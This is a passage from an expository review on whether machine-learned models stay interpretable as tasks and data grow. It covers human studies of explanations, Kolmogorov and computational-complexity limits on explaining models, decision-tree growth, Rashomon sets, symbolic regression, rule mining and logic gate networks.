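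The researchers first tested explanations of ordinary noughts and crosses on three groups and found no consistent effect. They thought this was partly because most adults already played well. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories spread over three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning sets match the lines in noughts and crosses, but the layout hides this.

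A logic learner produced a theory of how to win in one, two or three moves. To win in two, for instance, a player should make a move that creates two threats to win and leaves the opponent with none. The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling scores on a first test. All of them practised on nine positions and saw the right answers, but only half also received explanations based on the theory. The results differed with the number of moves:

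| Moves needed to win | Predicted by the cognitive window | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One | No benefit, because the theory saves no work | No clear difference from the self-taught group |
| Two | Benefit, because the theory is short and saves work | Better than the self-taught group (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Harm, because seven rules are too many | Scores fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

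Ai and colleagues conclude that the three-move theory left people worse off than learning unaided. This result is important if it holds, because the theory was correct and had only seven rules. However, they describe the p-value of 0.005 as being for a fall in the explained group's own scores, not for a direct comparison with the self-taught group after training. A smaller sample of students showed no significant harm.

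The researchers also set the bound after seeing how people did. They estimated that online participants could take in two rules and students four, based on how much of the theory people could describe in writing after the test. The results are therefore consistent with the cognitive window, but they do not test a limit fixed in advance. Ai and colleagues call their results preliminary.

People may be able to learn more in stages than they can take in at once. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. Participants did better if they learned to merge before they learned to sort. Explanations from machine-learned rules also helped them adopt better strategies.

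### From ten rules to thousands

These experiments used tiny models. Lage and colleagues tested models with up to ten lines plus a few definitions, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues up to eight inputs, and Muggleton and colleagues up to eight rules. None of the learned programs that people read was anywhere near a hundred lines long. By comparison, Quinlan's chess tree had 177 nodes and XCON had 6,200 rules.

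Extending the trends to larger models would be a mistake. At one extra second per line, 6,200 rules would add less than two hours, not enough time to understand XCON. Unlike XCON's rules, the alien rules did not change a shared memory or trigger one another, so each extra line gave readers few new interactions to think about.

The failures do not show where the limit is for experts either. Most participants were new to the material and worked alone for less than an hour, while an engineering team can study a model for weeks, run it on test cases and keep notes. Experience helped even with the family programs. In a pilot study by Muggleton and colleagues, 13 of 16 computer science students with a strong background in Prolog answered every question correctly, and about a third of the group made notes as they worked.

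Most of the questions were also about a single input. None of these experiments measured how much harder a larger model is to check as a whole, as a regulator might need to do.

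## Must an accurate model of a complex task be large and hard to analyse?

The experiments on readers used tiny models, and a hard task may have no accurate model that small. Theorists have studied how many bits an accurate model of a hard task needs, and how much computation it takes to answer questions about a given model. A smaller model isn't always easier to analyse. No known method can analyse some programs that are only a few lines long, while software can quickly answer many questions about an enormous decision tree.

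### The shortest possible program

A very short program can print a million zeros. For a million coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole list. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x },

where |q| is the length of a program q and U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The choice of computer changes K by at most a constant, because a universal computer can simulate any other with a fixed amount of extra code. A model is also a program, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity of its own.

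Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, used this measure to study programs that predict sequences of bits. A predictor guesses each bit from the ones before it, and it has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that any computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n minus a constant.

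The proof builds a sequence that defeats the predictor by making each bit the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Generating the sequence takes only the predictor and a little code to flip its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n, because the predictor gets every bit wrong. The predictor's own complexity therefore cannot be much below n.

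This bound is nearly exact, because Legg also described a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that learns all these sequences. It runs every program of up to n bits in parallel and follows one whose output matches the bits seen so far.

Legg also shows that, for large enough n, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, even though such predictors exist. Suppose there were such a proof for n = 1,000,000. A program could check all possible proofs in order until it found one, then print the predictor it applies to. The program would need only the rules of the proof system and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 30 bits to encode. It would therefore be a short description of that predictor, contradicting the earlier theorem that no such predictor has a description much shorter than a million bits.

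This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg put the limit at around n = 1,000 (125 bytes) for reasonable choices of computer and proof system, and concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. It is still possible to prove more modest things about a particular model, such as that it never lends to people with three late payments.

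### From worst cases to ordinary tasks

Legg's bound applies to a predictor that has to learn every sequence up to some complexity. A predictor for one sequence never needs to be much more complex than the sequence, and it can be far simpler. A program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even if the sequence starts with a million coin flips.

Legg also worked out which sequences need a complex predictor. A single short predictor can learn all sequences whose first n bits can be produced by some program in fewer than 2^n steps for all large n. The other sequences are practically impossible to compute. For n = 100, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^30 steps, which would take a computer doing 10^18 steps a second about 40,000 years. Loan repayments and weather readings are presumably not that hard to compute.

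But this short predictor is too slow to use. After 100 bits, it would run about 2^101 programs for up to 2^101 steps each. If the measure of complexity includes computing time, Legg's argument applies again, because flipping a guess takes almost no extra time. A practical model may therefore have to be large partly because it has to be fast. Legg's theorems do not give the necessary size for any ordinary task, and for noisy data there may be simple models about as accurate as any other.

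A complex model can also be easy to read. A shop's list of 100,000 prices may be impossible to compress much, but anyone can look up a price in it and see why the till charged that amount.

### How the language changes the size

A model's size depends on the language it is written in as well as on the task. Consider parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. For 20 bits, a decision tree that tests one bit at a time must test all 20 on every path, because any untested bit could change the answer. The tree therefore has 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves. In Python, the same model can be written in one line as `sum(bits) % 2`.

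A plain list of rules for 20-bit parity needs 524,288 rules, one for each input with an odd number of 1s, and each rule has 20 conditions. A weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute parity even for two bits. A decision diagram, which is like a tree except that its branches can rejoin, needs only 39 tests because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. A neural network can compute 20-bit parity with 20 hidden units.

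This is consistent with the claim that Kolmogorov complexity changes little between computers, because that claim covers only general programming languages, and decision trees are not one. A general language can express any tree with a little extra code, but a tree may need exponentially more space than an equivalent program. Parity is an artificial example, but Gaines's one-sentence version of Quinlan's twenty-leaf chess tree shows a milder form of the same effect. When a tree becomes huge, the task may be complicated, or trees may be a bad way to describe it.

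### Does a short learner grow into noise?

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) argues that an algorithm for general intelligence could start short but would not stay short, because it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Starting short might therefore not make it any safer. Wyeth describes the argument as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support.

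Part of the argument is about compression. A program can use any pattern in a string to shorten it, so a string that no program can shorten has no such patterns left and looks random. Wyeth suggests that understanding is a kind of compression. If so, a system with deep knowledge would look like noise from the outside, even though the right machine could run it.

A fully compressed string looks random, but it can still have a longer description that people can read, because full compression rules out only shorter descriptions. For example, a compressed file of a novel looks like noise, but a computer can quickly turn it back into the novel. Finding the readable description could take a lot of computation, though, since the shortest program for something may take a very long time to run. There is also no reason to assume that real learners reach full compression, since no algorithm can find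 the shortest program in every case.

Shapiro's unstructured chess trees partly support Wyeth, because they were about 11% smaller than the structured solution but harder to understand. A learner that optimises only for brevity may discard structure that readers rely on. In Shapiro's case, however, keeping the structure made the solution only slightly larger.

Wyeth also points to Legg's theorem and to large language models. A short program trains these models, but the trained network is what picks up new patterns from users' text, and that network is very complicated. Legg's theorem does not explain why these networks are so large, because it requires a complex predictor only for sequences that are practically impossible to compute, and nobody has shown that predicting text involves any such sequences.

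Another of Wyeth's reasons is Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, because every program that solves them has a much faster alternative. A reply to the essay explains that the faster programs replace more and more of a long calculation with stored answers, which no general method can compute. Here greater speed clearly requires a larger program, but the problems are specially constructed.

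A different reply gives a simpler reason to expect large models. If the source code of an intelligent system included the world's many facts, such as that tyres are usually black, it would be enormous. If the code left them out, it would define a learner that has to store them somewhere else. This argument is more convincing than the one from noise because it does not depend on unusual sequences or perfect compression. But it concerns only size, and some researchers expect the world to compress into abstractions that people can read.

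### The computing cost of an explanation

A reader can use software to answer questions about a large model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation answering such questions takes in the worst case. The models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The paper's decision diagrams include decision trees as a special case, and its linear models are weighted sums with a threshold, like the loan formula.

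| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
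| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which is usually manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample instead. Most researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than either, and #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

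The difficulty of finding the smallest change to an input that reverses a decision depends on the type of model. In a decision diagram, software can start from the final answers and work upwards, recording at each test the fewest changes that would lead to the opposite answer. In a linear model, it can rank the inputs by how much they support the decision and reverse the most important ones first. Neither method works for neural networks in general, because a network can imitate any logical formula, including those that encode the hardest problems in NP.

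Linear models do badly only on counting. Software can still find the exact count in reasonable time if the weights are small whole numbers, like the points on a simple scorecard, and can approximate it efficiently otherwise. Under standard assumptions, no efficient approximation exists for networks. Deeper networks also appear harder to explain than shallow ones. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, given limits on the precision of the weights and a further assumption about complexity classes.

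These results support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than networks, but Barceló and colleagues do not present the amount of computation an explanation requires as the definitive measure of interpretability. Worst cases may be rare in practice, and a reader may not understand an answer that software found quickly.

The comparison also measures running time relative to the size of the model, not the difficulty of the task. For parity on 20 bits, an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the tree's size still has to process a tree with over a million leaves, while the equivalent network has 20 hidden units. A short model can also need long explanations. The one-line parity program is easy to read, but all 20 bits are needed to guarantee any of its answers.

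### Unnecessary tests in decision trees

People usually explain a tree's decision by reading out the path that led to it. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) showed that this path often includes tests that do not affect the decision.

The small loan tree from the beginning has this problem. It approves an applicant with one late payment, high debt and a six-year credit history after three tests. But the debt is irrelevant, because the tree approves anyone with fewer than three late payments and at least five years of history. It also refuses anyone with high debt and a short history, yet the path to that refusal first checks that the applicant has fewer than three late payments. Two of the tree's four paths therefore contain an unnecessary test, and an applicant who reads one of them could wrongly conclude that the test mattered.

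For some tasks, no tree can avoid this. Suppose a model should answer "yes" if at least one of m inputs is 1. Whatever order a tree tests them in, one path passes through m − 1 zeros before reaching a 1. That path has m tests, but the final 1 alone guarantees the answer.

Izza and colleagues also found unnecessary tests in trees from textbooks and in trees that researchers optimised to be small. In published examples of these optimised trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths had at least one unnecessary test. One path had five tests when two were enough. In some larger trees trained on complex data, unnecessary inputs outnumbered necessary ones by more than seven to one.

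A reader who relies on the printed path may be misled, but software can remove the unnecessary tests in polynomial time. It drops one test at a time and checks whether the remaining tests still rule out every path to a different answer. If they do, it leaves the test out. The resulting explanation contains no unnecessary tests, though a different explanation might be shorter. Finding the shortest one is the NP-complete problem in the table.

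### Explaining one decision or the whole model

A regulator may want to know which inputs ever affect a model's decisions, for instance to find out whether it uses age. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that, for trees and neural networks, answering this question is often easier than explaining one decision, though one might expect the opposite.

This is because one decision can have many minimal explanations. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least ten of twenty criteria. If an applicant meets all twenty, any ten of them guarantee approval, which gives 184,756 equally short explanations. By contrast, only one minimal set of inputs determines the model's answer in every case. For a decision tree, software can find this set in polynomial time, but finding the smallest explanation for one decision is NP-complete. For neural networks, both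 problems are hard, but finding the set for the whole model is easier.

For linear models, by contrast, finding the smallest explanation for one decision takes polynomial time, but finding the inputs that matter overall is coNP-complete. Suppose a scorecard gives 4 points for each of two criteria and 1 point for a third, and approves at 4 points. The third criterion has a positive weight but can never change a decision. This is easy to see with three criteria, but with hundreds, someone may have to search a huge number of combinations to find one in which a small weight changes the decision. A reader can therefore see every weight in a linear model and still not know which inputs have any effect.

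Answering these "global" questions is a narrower task than understanding a whole model. Knowing that a tree with a million leaves never uses age is valuable to a regulator, but it does not explain how the tree uses its other inputs.

*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to how much an applicant's details could change without affecting the decision. It finds that the answer is again easier to compute for decision diagrams and linear models than for neural networks with several layers.

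Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied models that combine the votes of smaller models, like the credit models with thousands of trees that FICO described. Such a model can be hard to explain even if each member is tiny. Two linear models are enough to make it hard to find the smallest change to the input that would reverse the combined model's decision.

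Trees are easier to analyse. If the number of trees is fixed, software can answer four of the paper's five types of question in polynomial time. The fifth, finding the smallest explanation, is already hard for one tree. But the work grows very quickly with the number of trees, because the software may have to consider every combination of leaves. Three trees with eight leaves each have 512 combinations, while a hundred such trees have about 2 × 10^90. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This helps software, but people find large trees harder to use, so the best design may depend on whether a person or a program will do the analysis.

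### Short code that nobody can fully analyse

Trees, linear models and the networks in these studies all finish after a limited number of steps. A program with a loop may have no such limit, and even a very short one can be impossible to analyse with known methods.

The best-known example applies one rule repeatedly, starting from any positive whole number. The rule halves an even number, and multiplies an odd number by 3 and adds 1. The sequence reaches 1 after 10 steps from 26 and 18 steps from 28, but from 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

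A child can carry out each step of the Collatz procedure, but nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. Angeltveit (2026) writes in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture for all n < 2^N* that a proof seems out of reach with current techniques. The same paper reports that Barina has checked every starting number below 2^71, or about 2.4 × 10^21.

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems later in 2026, but not the Collatz conjecture. In late November, *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) still used it as an example of a problem that is easy to state and hard to prove. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents collaborate on mathematics, lists a partial result from September, a computer-checked proof by Lech Mazur that at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 × ln(n) steps. For n = 27 that limit is 34 steps, but 27 takes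 more than three times as many.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that the proof-checking program Lean accepted. It worked only because of a bug in Lean's core, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report, but someone could have used it to "prove" any statement, according to Lean's release note (2026). People who rely on software to analyse a model they cannot follow therefore also have to trust that software.

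Someone may eventually settle the Collatz conjecture, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. So if a learner can output any program, no general method can fully analyse everything it might output. Designers can avoid this by restricting the language, for example by allowing only loops that run a fixed number of times. The loop in the loan program described earlier always runs 24 times.

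Restricting the inputs can also make a program easier to analyse. A lender's program might approve an application if its reference number reaches 1 under the Collatz rule. No lender will ever receive 2^71 applications, and Barina's calculations show that the program would approve every application numbered below that, which a reader could not have worked out from the code.

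## Do trees, rules and formulas stay readable as data grow?

Researchers cannot tell from theory how large a model has to be for an ordinary task such as predicting loan repayments, so they have trained readable models on different amounts of data and recorded each model's size and accuracy.

### Decision trees keep growing after they stop improving

A standard learner such as Quinlan's C4.5 grows a tree and then prunes it, removing branches that seem to fit noise in the data. In principle, pruning should keep the tree from getting larger once extra data reveal nothing new.

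Oates and Jensen (1997), in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, tested how the amount of training data affects tree size, using 19 datasets and five pruning methods. They trained trees on 5% of the examples, then 10%, and so on up to 100%. For each dataset, they found the point where accuracy came within about 1% of its final value and measured how the tree grew after that.

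With C4.5's default pruning, accuracy levelled off early on 16 of the 19 datasets, but on all 16 the tree kept growing as the data grew, often almost linearly. Trees trained only up to the levelling-off point were on average 38% smaller than trees trained on all the data, and Oates and Jensen put the average loss of accuracy at less than 0.2%. In half of the 16 cases, the smaller tree was more accurate.

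Larger trees are sometimes more accurate. Catlett, cited by Oates and Jensen, found that trees built from extremely large datasets were larger and more accurate than trees built from half the data. Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, found that the error of C4.5's trees falls as a power of the number of examples, so each improvement needs more data than the last. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, for instance, halving it takes four times as many examples. A tree that grows in proportion to its data would then have four times as many leaves.

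Noise explains much of the growth. Suppose a lender's records contained only a random reference number and the result of a coin flip. If the records were sorted by number, about half of neighbouring pairs would have different results, so a tree that fits n records perfectly would need about n/2 leaves. It would have 500 leaves for a thousand records and 500,000 for a million, even though the number doesn't predict the flip. *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning* (2011) proves that trees grow linearly with the number of records whenever the inputs are unrelated to the classes.

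The same paper explains why pruning may not help. Reduced-error pruning tests each branch on examples the learner has set aside, and replaces the branch with a single leaf if that does no worse. But a larger tree has more branches that can do well on those examples by luck. If noisy real data behave like the random case, the probability of pruning away the useless tree falls exponentially towards zero as the data grow.

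Wrong labels also make trees larger. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) found that removing suspicious examples before training made the trees substantially smaller. Some of this reduction may come from having fewer examples. Oates and Jensen analysed a similar method and attributed about 42% of the reduction in tree size to the smaller training set.

*Generalization in decision trees and DNF* points out that the number of leaves can overstate how complicated a tree is. If a few leaves handle nearly all applicants, someone who reads those leaves knows most of what the tree does. A regulator looking for rare mistreatment would still have to read the other leaves.

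### Combining readable trees

People who want more accuracy usually combine many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

The statistician Leo Breiman invented random forests and helped develop CART, another standard tree learner. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, as quoted in Rudin (2025), *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. He also wrote that doctors could not interpret "a black box containing fifty trees hooked together".

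In a boosted model, the two-hundredth tree predicts the error left by the first 199, so its tests mean little on their own. Each tree in a forest makes sense separately, but a path through it explains only that tree's vote, which may differ from the forest's prediction.

There is an important exception. If every tree tests only one input, software can add up all the trees that test debt into one curve, all those that test late payments into another, and so on. The result is a generalised additive model, or GAM:

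g(y) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each f is a curve that a person can look at and g is a fixed function, such as the one that turns a probability into a score. A thousand trees on three inputs become three curves. The explainable boosting machines that Billa and colleagues tested build their curves from trees in this way. Once a tree tests two inputs, the reader needs a heat map instead of a curve, and for three or more there is no simple picture. The number of trees therefore matters less than whether they combine several inputs.

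### Searching for the best small tree

C4.5 and CART are greedy, meaning they choose the test that looks best at each step without considering later tests. This can fail badly if, for example, a lender should approve applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions. Neither condition may look useful alone, so the learner may choose an irrelevant test instead.

Optimal sparse tree methods compare whole trees. They look for the tree with the lowest value of

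error + λ × number of leaves,

where λ is a price that the user sets. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to be worth at least one more correct answer per hundred training cases. With two classes, a single leaf is wrong at most half the time, so the best tree cannot have more than 1 + 0.5/λ = 51 leaves, however many records there are. This prevents the growth that Oates and Jensen found, at the cost of ignoring patterns that affect few cases.

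The difficulty is computing time. With k yes-or-no features and a depth of d, an exact search may have to consider on the order of (2k)^d sub-problems, which is 320 billion for 100 features and a depth of five. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method that searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and chooses greedily near the leaves, where greedy choices do less harm. On bicycle-rental data, it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for an exact method, and performed similarly.

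Most of their trees had a maximum depth of five, and so at most 32 leaves. Earlier studies cited by Babbar and colleagues found that greedy trees were one or two percentage points less accurate than optimal ones on average, and up to ten points less accurate on some datasets. Greedy learning therefore causes some of the accuracy loss that might be attributed to readability.

Another approach uses an opaque model to train a readable one. In *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, Ghose and Ravindran (2019) train an accurate model of any kind, then use its uncertainty about each example to choose which examples a decision tree should learn from. This makes training much more complicated but keeps the tree small. In a small demonstration, it raised a depth-five tree's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, from 0.63 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the opaque model. The benefit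 disappears once the tree is allowed to grow large enough.

### Why noisy data favour simple models

Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin argues that it does not exist for most tabular data (rows and columns) whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and includes GAMs and optimised trees. Breiman was probably thinking of linear models and CART. The risk that someone reoffends falls with age and then levels off. A GAM can show this with one curve, but a linear model has to make risk rise or fall steadily.

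Rudin's examples include credit scoring. Bruce Hoadley, who worked at FICO, told Breiman that models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well, and that a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. In Rudin's own work on manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and power engineers who could read the simple model helped find errors in the data. FICO later admitted that an ensemble of trees predicted better than its scorecard, which suggests that simple models don't always match complex ones, even within credit scoring.

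*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation in terms of the *Rashomon set*, which is every model whose error on the training data is within a small margin of the best. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all the models under consideration that belong to this set. The name comes from Breiman, who used "Rashomon effect" to mean that many different models can fit the same data about equally well.

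Semenova and colleagues begin their explanation with noise, which makes a model's measured error more variable. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, the variance of its error on a single case is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If 20% of the labels are then reversed at random, the model's predictions differ from 26% of them, and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19. Greater variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new data. An analyst who checks the model on separate data will notice this and choose a simpler type of model. When they added noise to four real datasets, the tree depth that worked best on separate data did fall.

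Simpler types of model also tend to have higher Rashomon ratios. On 14 datasets, the ratio fell as the maximum tree depth rose from one test to seven, because the number of bad trees grew faster than the number of good ones. If many different models are good, it is more likely that some of them are simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler accurate model exists.

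Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that experiments, more than tight mathematical bounds, support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets. The argument also seems to weaken as data grow. Their bound on the gap between training error and true error includes a noise term that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With a hundred times as many examples, the same noise adds a tenth as much to the bound, so the analyst has less reason to avoid complex models. A small model then remains competitive only if the underlying pattern is simple or a simple model can approximate it closely.

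Researchers can now list many of the good small trees rather than just one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a method that lists them from best to worst, and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) gives examples found with a penalty of λ = 0.005 per leaf. On FICO's home-equity loan data, the approximate method of Babbar and colleagues returned 542 trees, of which 528 met the exact definition of near-optimal.

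An expert can choose the tree that makes most sense from such a list. But the choice affects the explanation, because two trees that predict equally well may refuse the same applicant for different reasons. A readable tree shows why the model refused someone, but since there are hundreds of alternatives, that reason may not be why people fail to repay.

### Where small models fall behind

Rudin's claim does not cover image recognition or language. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, and very complex neural networks do best on such problems. Not every noise-free problem is hard, however. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that almost any method performs well on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. But the models that perform well need not be small, and the three-test digit tree described earlier was right only half the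 time.

*XNNTab* (2025) also found that a single decision tree had a lower F1 score than XGBoost, a widely used program for boosting trees, on all seven tabular datasets tested. The gap ranged from 0.015 to 0.19, and was largest on a dataset where the tree scored 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. Optimising the tree might recover part of the largest gap, but that gap is much larger than the usual difference between greedy and optimal trees.

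In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a generalized additive model (GAM) scored 0.900 and an opaque model 0.917 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper describes this gap as a real loss in performance. A lender that makes millions of decisions might care about this difference, while a hospital might accept it in return for being able to check the model.

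### Formulas and bloat

Symbolic regression often uses genetic programming, which starts with random formulas, keeps those that fit the data best, and makes new ones by altering them or exchanging parts between them. Over many rounds, the formulas tend to get longer without fitting better, which researchers call bloat. For example, adding y − y to a formula lengthens it without changing its value. Such padding can help a formula survive, because a random alteration is then less likely to change a part that affects its value.

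Designers can limit bloat by capping or penalising length. Some programs keep the best formula of each length and let the user choose. In 2021, La Cava and colleagues introduced SRBench, a benchmark that compares methods on accuracy and simplicity. It covered 14 symbolic regression methods and seven other learners on 252 problems. On real-world data, the best symbolic methods combined genetic search with better ways of fitting constants or choosing which parts of formulas to exchange. In the newer comparison by Billa and colleagues, symbolic regression and explainable boosting machines predicted numbers best among the readable methods.

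Formulas without padding can still become long. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, used a leading program, PySR, to fit formulas to measurements of the stress in a piece of aluminium as it was stretched at 300°C. Engineers can describe the stress curve in a few words, as a straight section followed by a bend where the metal starts to deform permanently. The table shows how well some of PySR's formulas fitted the measurements. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

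| Terms in the formula | R² |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 |
| 6 | 0.733 |
| 10 | 0.770 |
| 15 | 0.933 |
| 18 | 0.970 |

The 18-term formula takes the cosine of an expression that contains another cosine, which itself contains an exponential. A reader could calculate its value but would learn little about aluminium from it. The curve has no short formula built from sines, logarithms and exponentials, so better accuracy required a longer and less meaningful one.

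### Judging a formula by how its parts combine

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar therefore propose to define transparency by the way a formula is built, instead of by its length. They allow the learner to use any curve of one variable, which the reader sees as a plot. Two rules then determine which expressions count as transparent:

1. Any curve applied to a single variable is transparent, and so is any curve applied to a transparent expression.
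2. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two transparent expressions gives another one, provided that they have no variables in common.

The second rule lets a reader study each part separately. If one part ranges from 2 to 3 and another from 10 to 20, their product ranges from 20 to 60. If both parts depended on the same variable, the product's range could be narrower, and the reader would have to consider them together.

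Each variable can therefore appear only once. An expression with n variables has at most 4n − 2 parts once redundancies, such as a curve applied directly to another curve, are removed. This limit depends on the number of inputs, not the amount of data. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar report that 86 of 100 physics equations in a standard collection can be written this way. The law of cosines, as usually written, breaks the second rule because both side lengths appear twice.

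They tested the idea on a simulated problem, which was to predict the temperature of ice or water after heating it. The inputs were the energy E, the mass m and the starting temperature t₀. A GAM reached an R² of 0.758, and a 40-term formula from PySR reached 0.867. Their own method reached 0.999 with

t = s₁(E/m + s₂(t₀)),

where s₁ and s₂ are curves. The plot of s₁ rises, stays flat while the ice melts, rises again, and stays flat while the water boils. The researchers could read physical quantities from it, such as 78.85 calories per gram to melt ice, close to the true value of 79.72.

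Here a better vocabulary made the model both shorter and more accurate. But the researchers describe their program as slow and mainly illustrative, and the rules do not guarantee that people will understand the result. With 100 inputs, an expression could have 398 parts. The complexity can also move into the curves. The graph of the rule 4x(1 − x) from the first section is a simple arch. Applying the rule 40 times still gives a curve of one variable, but that curve has 2³⁹ peaks, about 550 billion, which is too many for any plot to show. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar concede that some curves may be hard to interpret and that practical systems may need further limits.

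### Rules mined from large collections of facts

Rule learners have some of the same problems as trees. RIPPER, for instance, learns one rule at a time and removes the examples that rule covers before learning the next. In experiments with RIPPER and C4.5's rule-learning program, adding data often increased model size linearly without a significant gain in accuracy.

Rule sets can become much larger when the data form a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Warsaw is in Poland". AnyBURL, a program that Meilicke and colleagues introduced in 2019, follows random paths through such a graph and turns them into general rules. From these two facts and Curie's Polish nationality, it could form the rule that people born in a city have the nationality of the country the city is in. It then estimates the rule's confidence, the share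 of its predictions that are correct, and keeps searching for rules until its time runs out.

FB15k-237, a standard test graph, has 237 types of link. That allows 237 × 474², or about 53 million, possible rules that predict one type of link from a chain of two links, each followed in either direction. Rules that mention particular people or places add many more. Only some of these rules have support in the data, but a long search can still return far more than anyone could read.

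A single prediction is much easier to follow than the whole rule set. AnyBURL ranks possible answers mainly by the most confident rule that supports each one, so a user can read that rule and judge whether it makes sense. To find out whether the rule set ever infers someone's religion from their birthplace, the user would need software to search all the rules.

### Circuits of logic gates

Each rule in AnyBURL's output at least has a meaning. Differentiable logic gate networks, which Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, consist entirely of logic once trained, but their individual parts have no such meaning. Each gate takes two bits and returns one, and there are 16 possible gates, including AND, OR and "exactly one of the two".

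The learner fixes the wiring at random and then chooses a type for every gate. It cannot adjust a choice between AND and OR gradually, so during training it replaces each gate with a weighted mixture of all 16 types. For inputs a and b between 0 and 1, AND becomes a × b and OR becomes a + b − a × b. The learner can adjust the weights by the same method that trains neural networks. After training, it keeps the type with the largest weight at each gate and discards the weights.

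On MNIST, a circuit of 48,000 gates classified 97.7% of the digits correctly, and one of 384,000 gates reached 98.5%. In 2024, Petersen and colleagues used 61 million gates to reach 86.3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. A person working through one gate per second without a break would need almost two years to classify one photograph.

Anyone can learn the 16 kinds of gate in a few minutes, but a gate deep in the circuit usually does not correspond to anything a person could name. Software does not easily solve this problem either, because in the worst case, finding the smallest change to an image that would alter the answer is as hard for these circuits as for neural networks.

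## Do synthesized programs and learned libraries stay readable?

A circuit of logic gates has to repeat a group of gates wherever it needs the same calculation. A program can repeat the calculation with a loop, or define it once as a function and call it by name. Programs can therefore stay much shorter than circuits as tasks get harder, but this helps only if a learner can find such programs and people can understand their functions.

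### How a computer searches for a program

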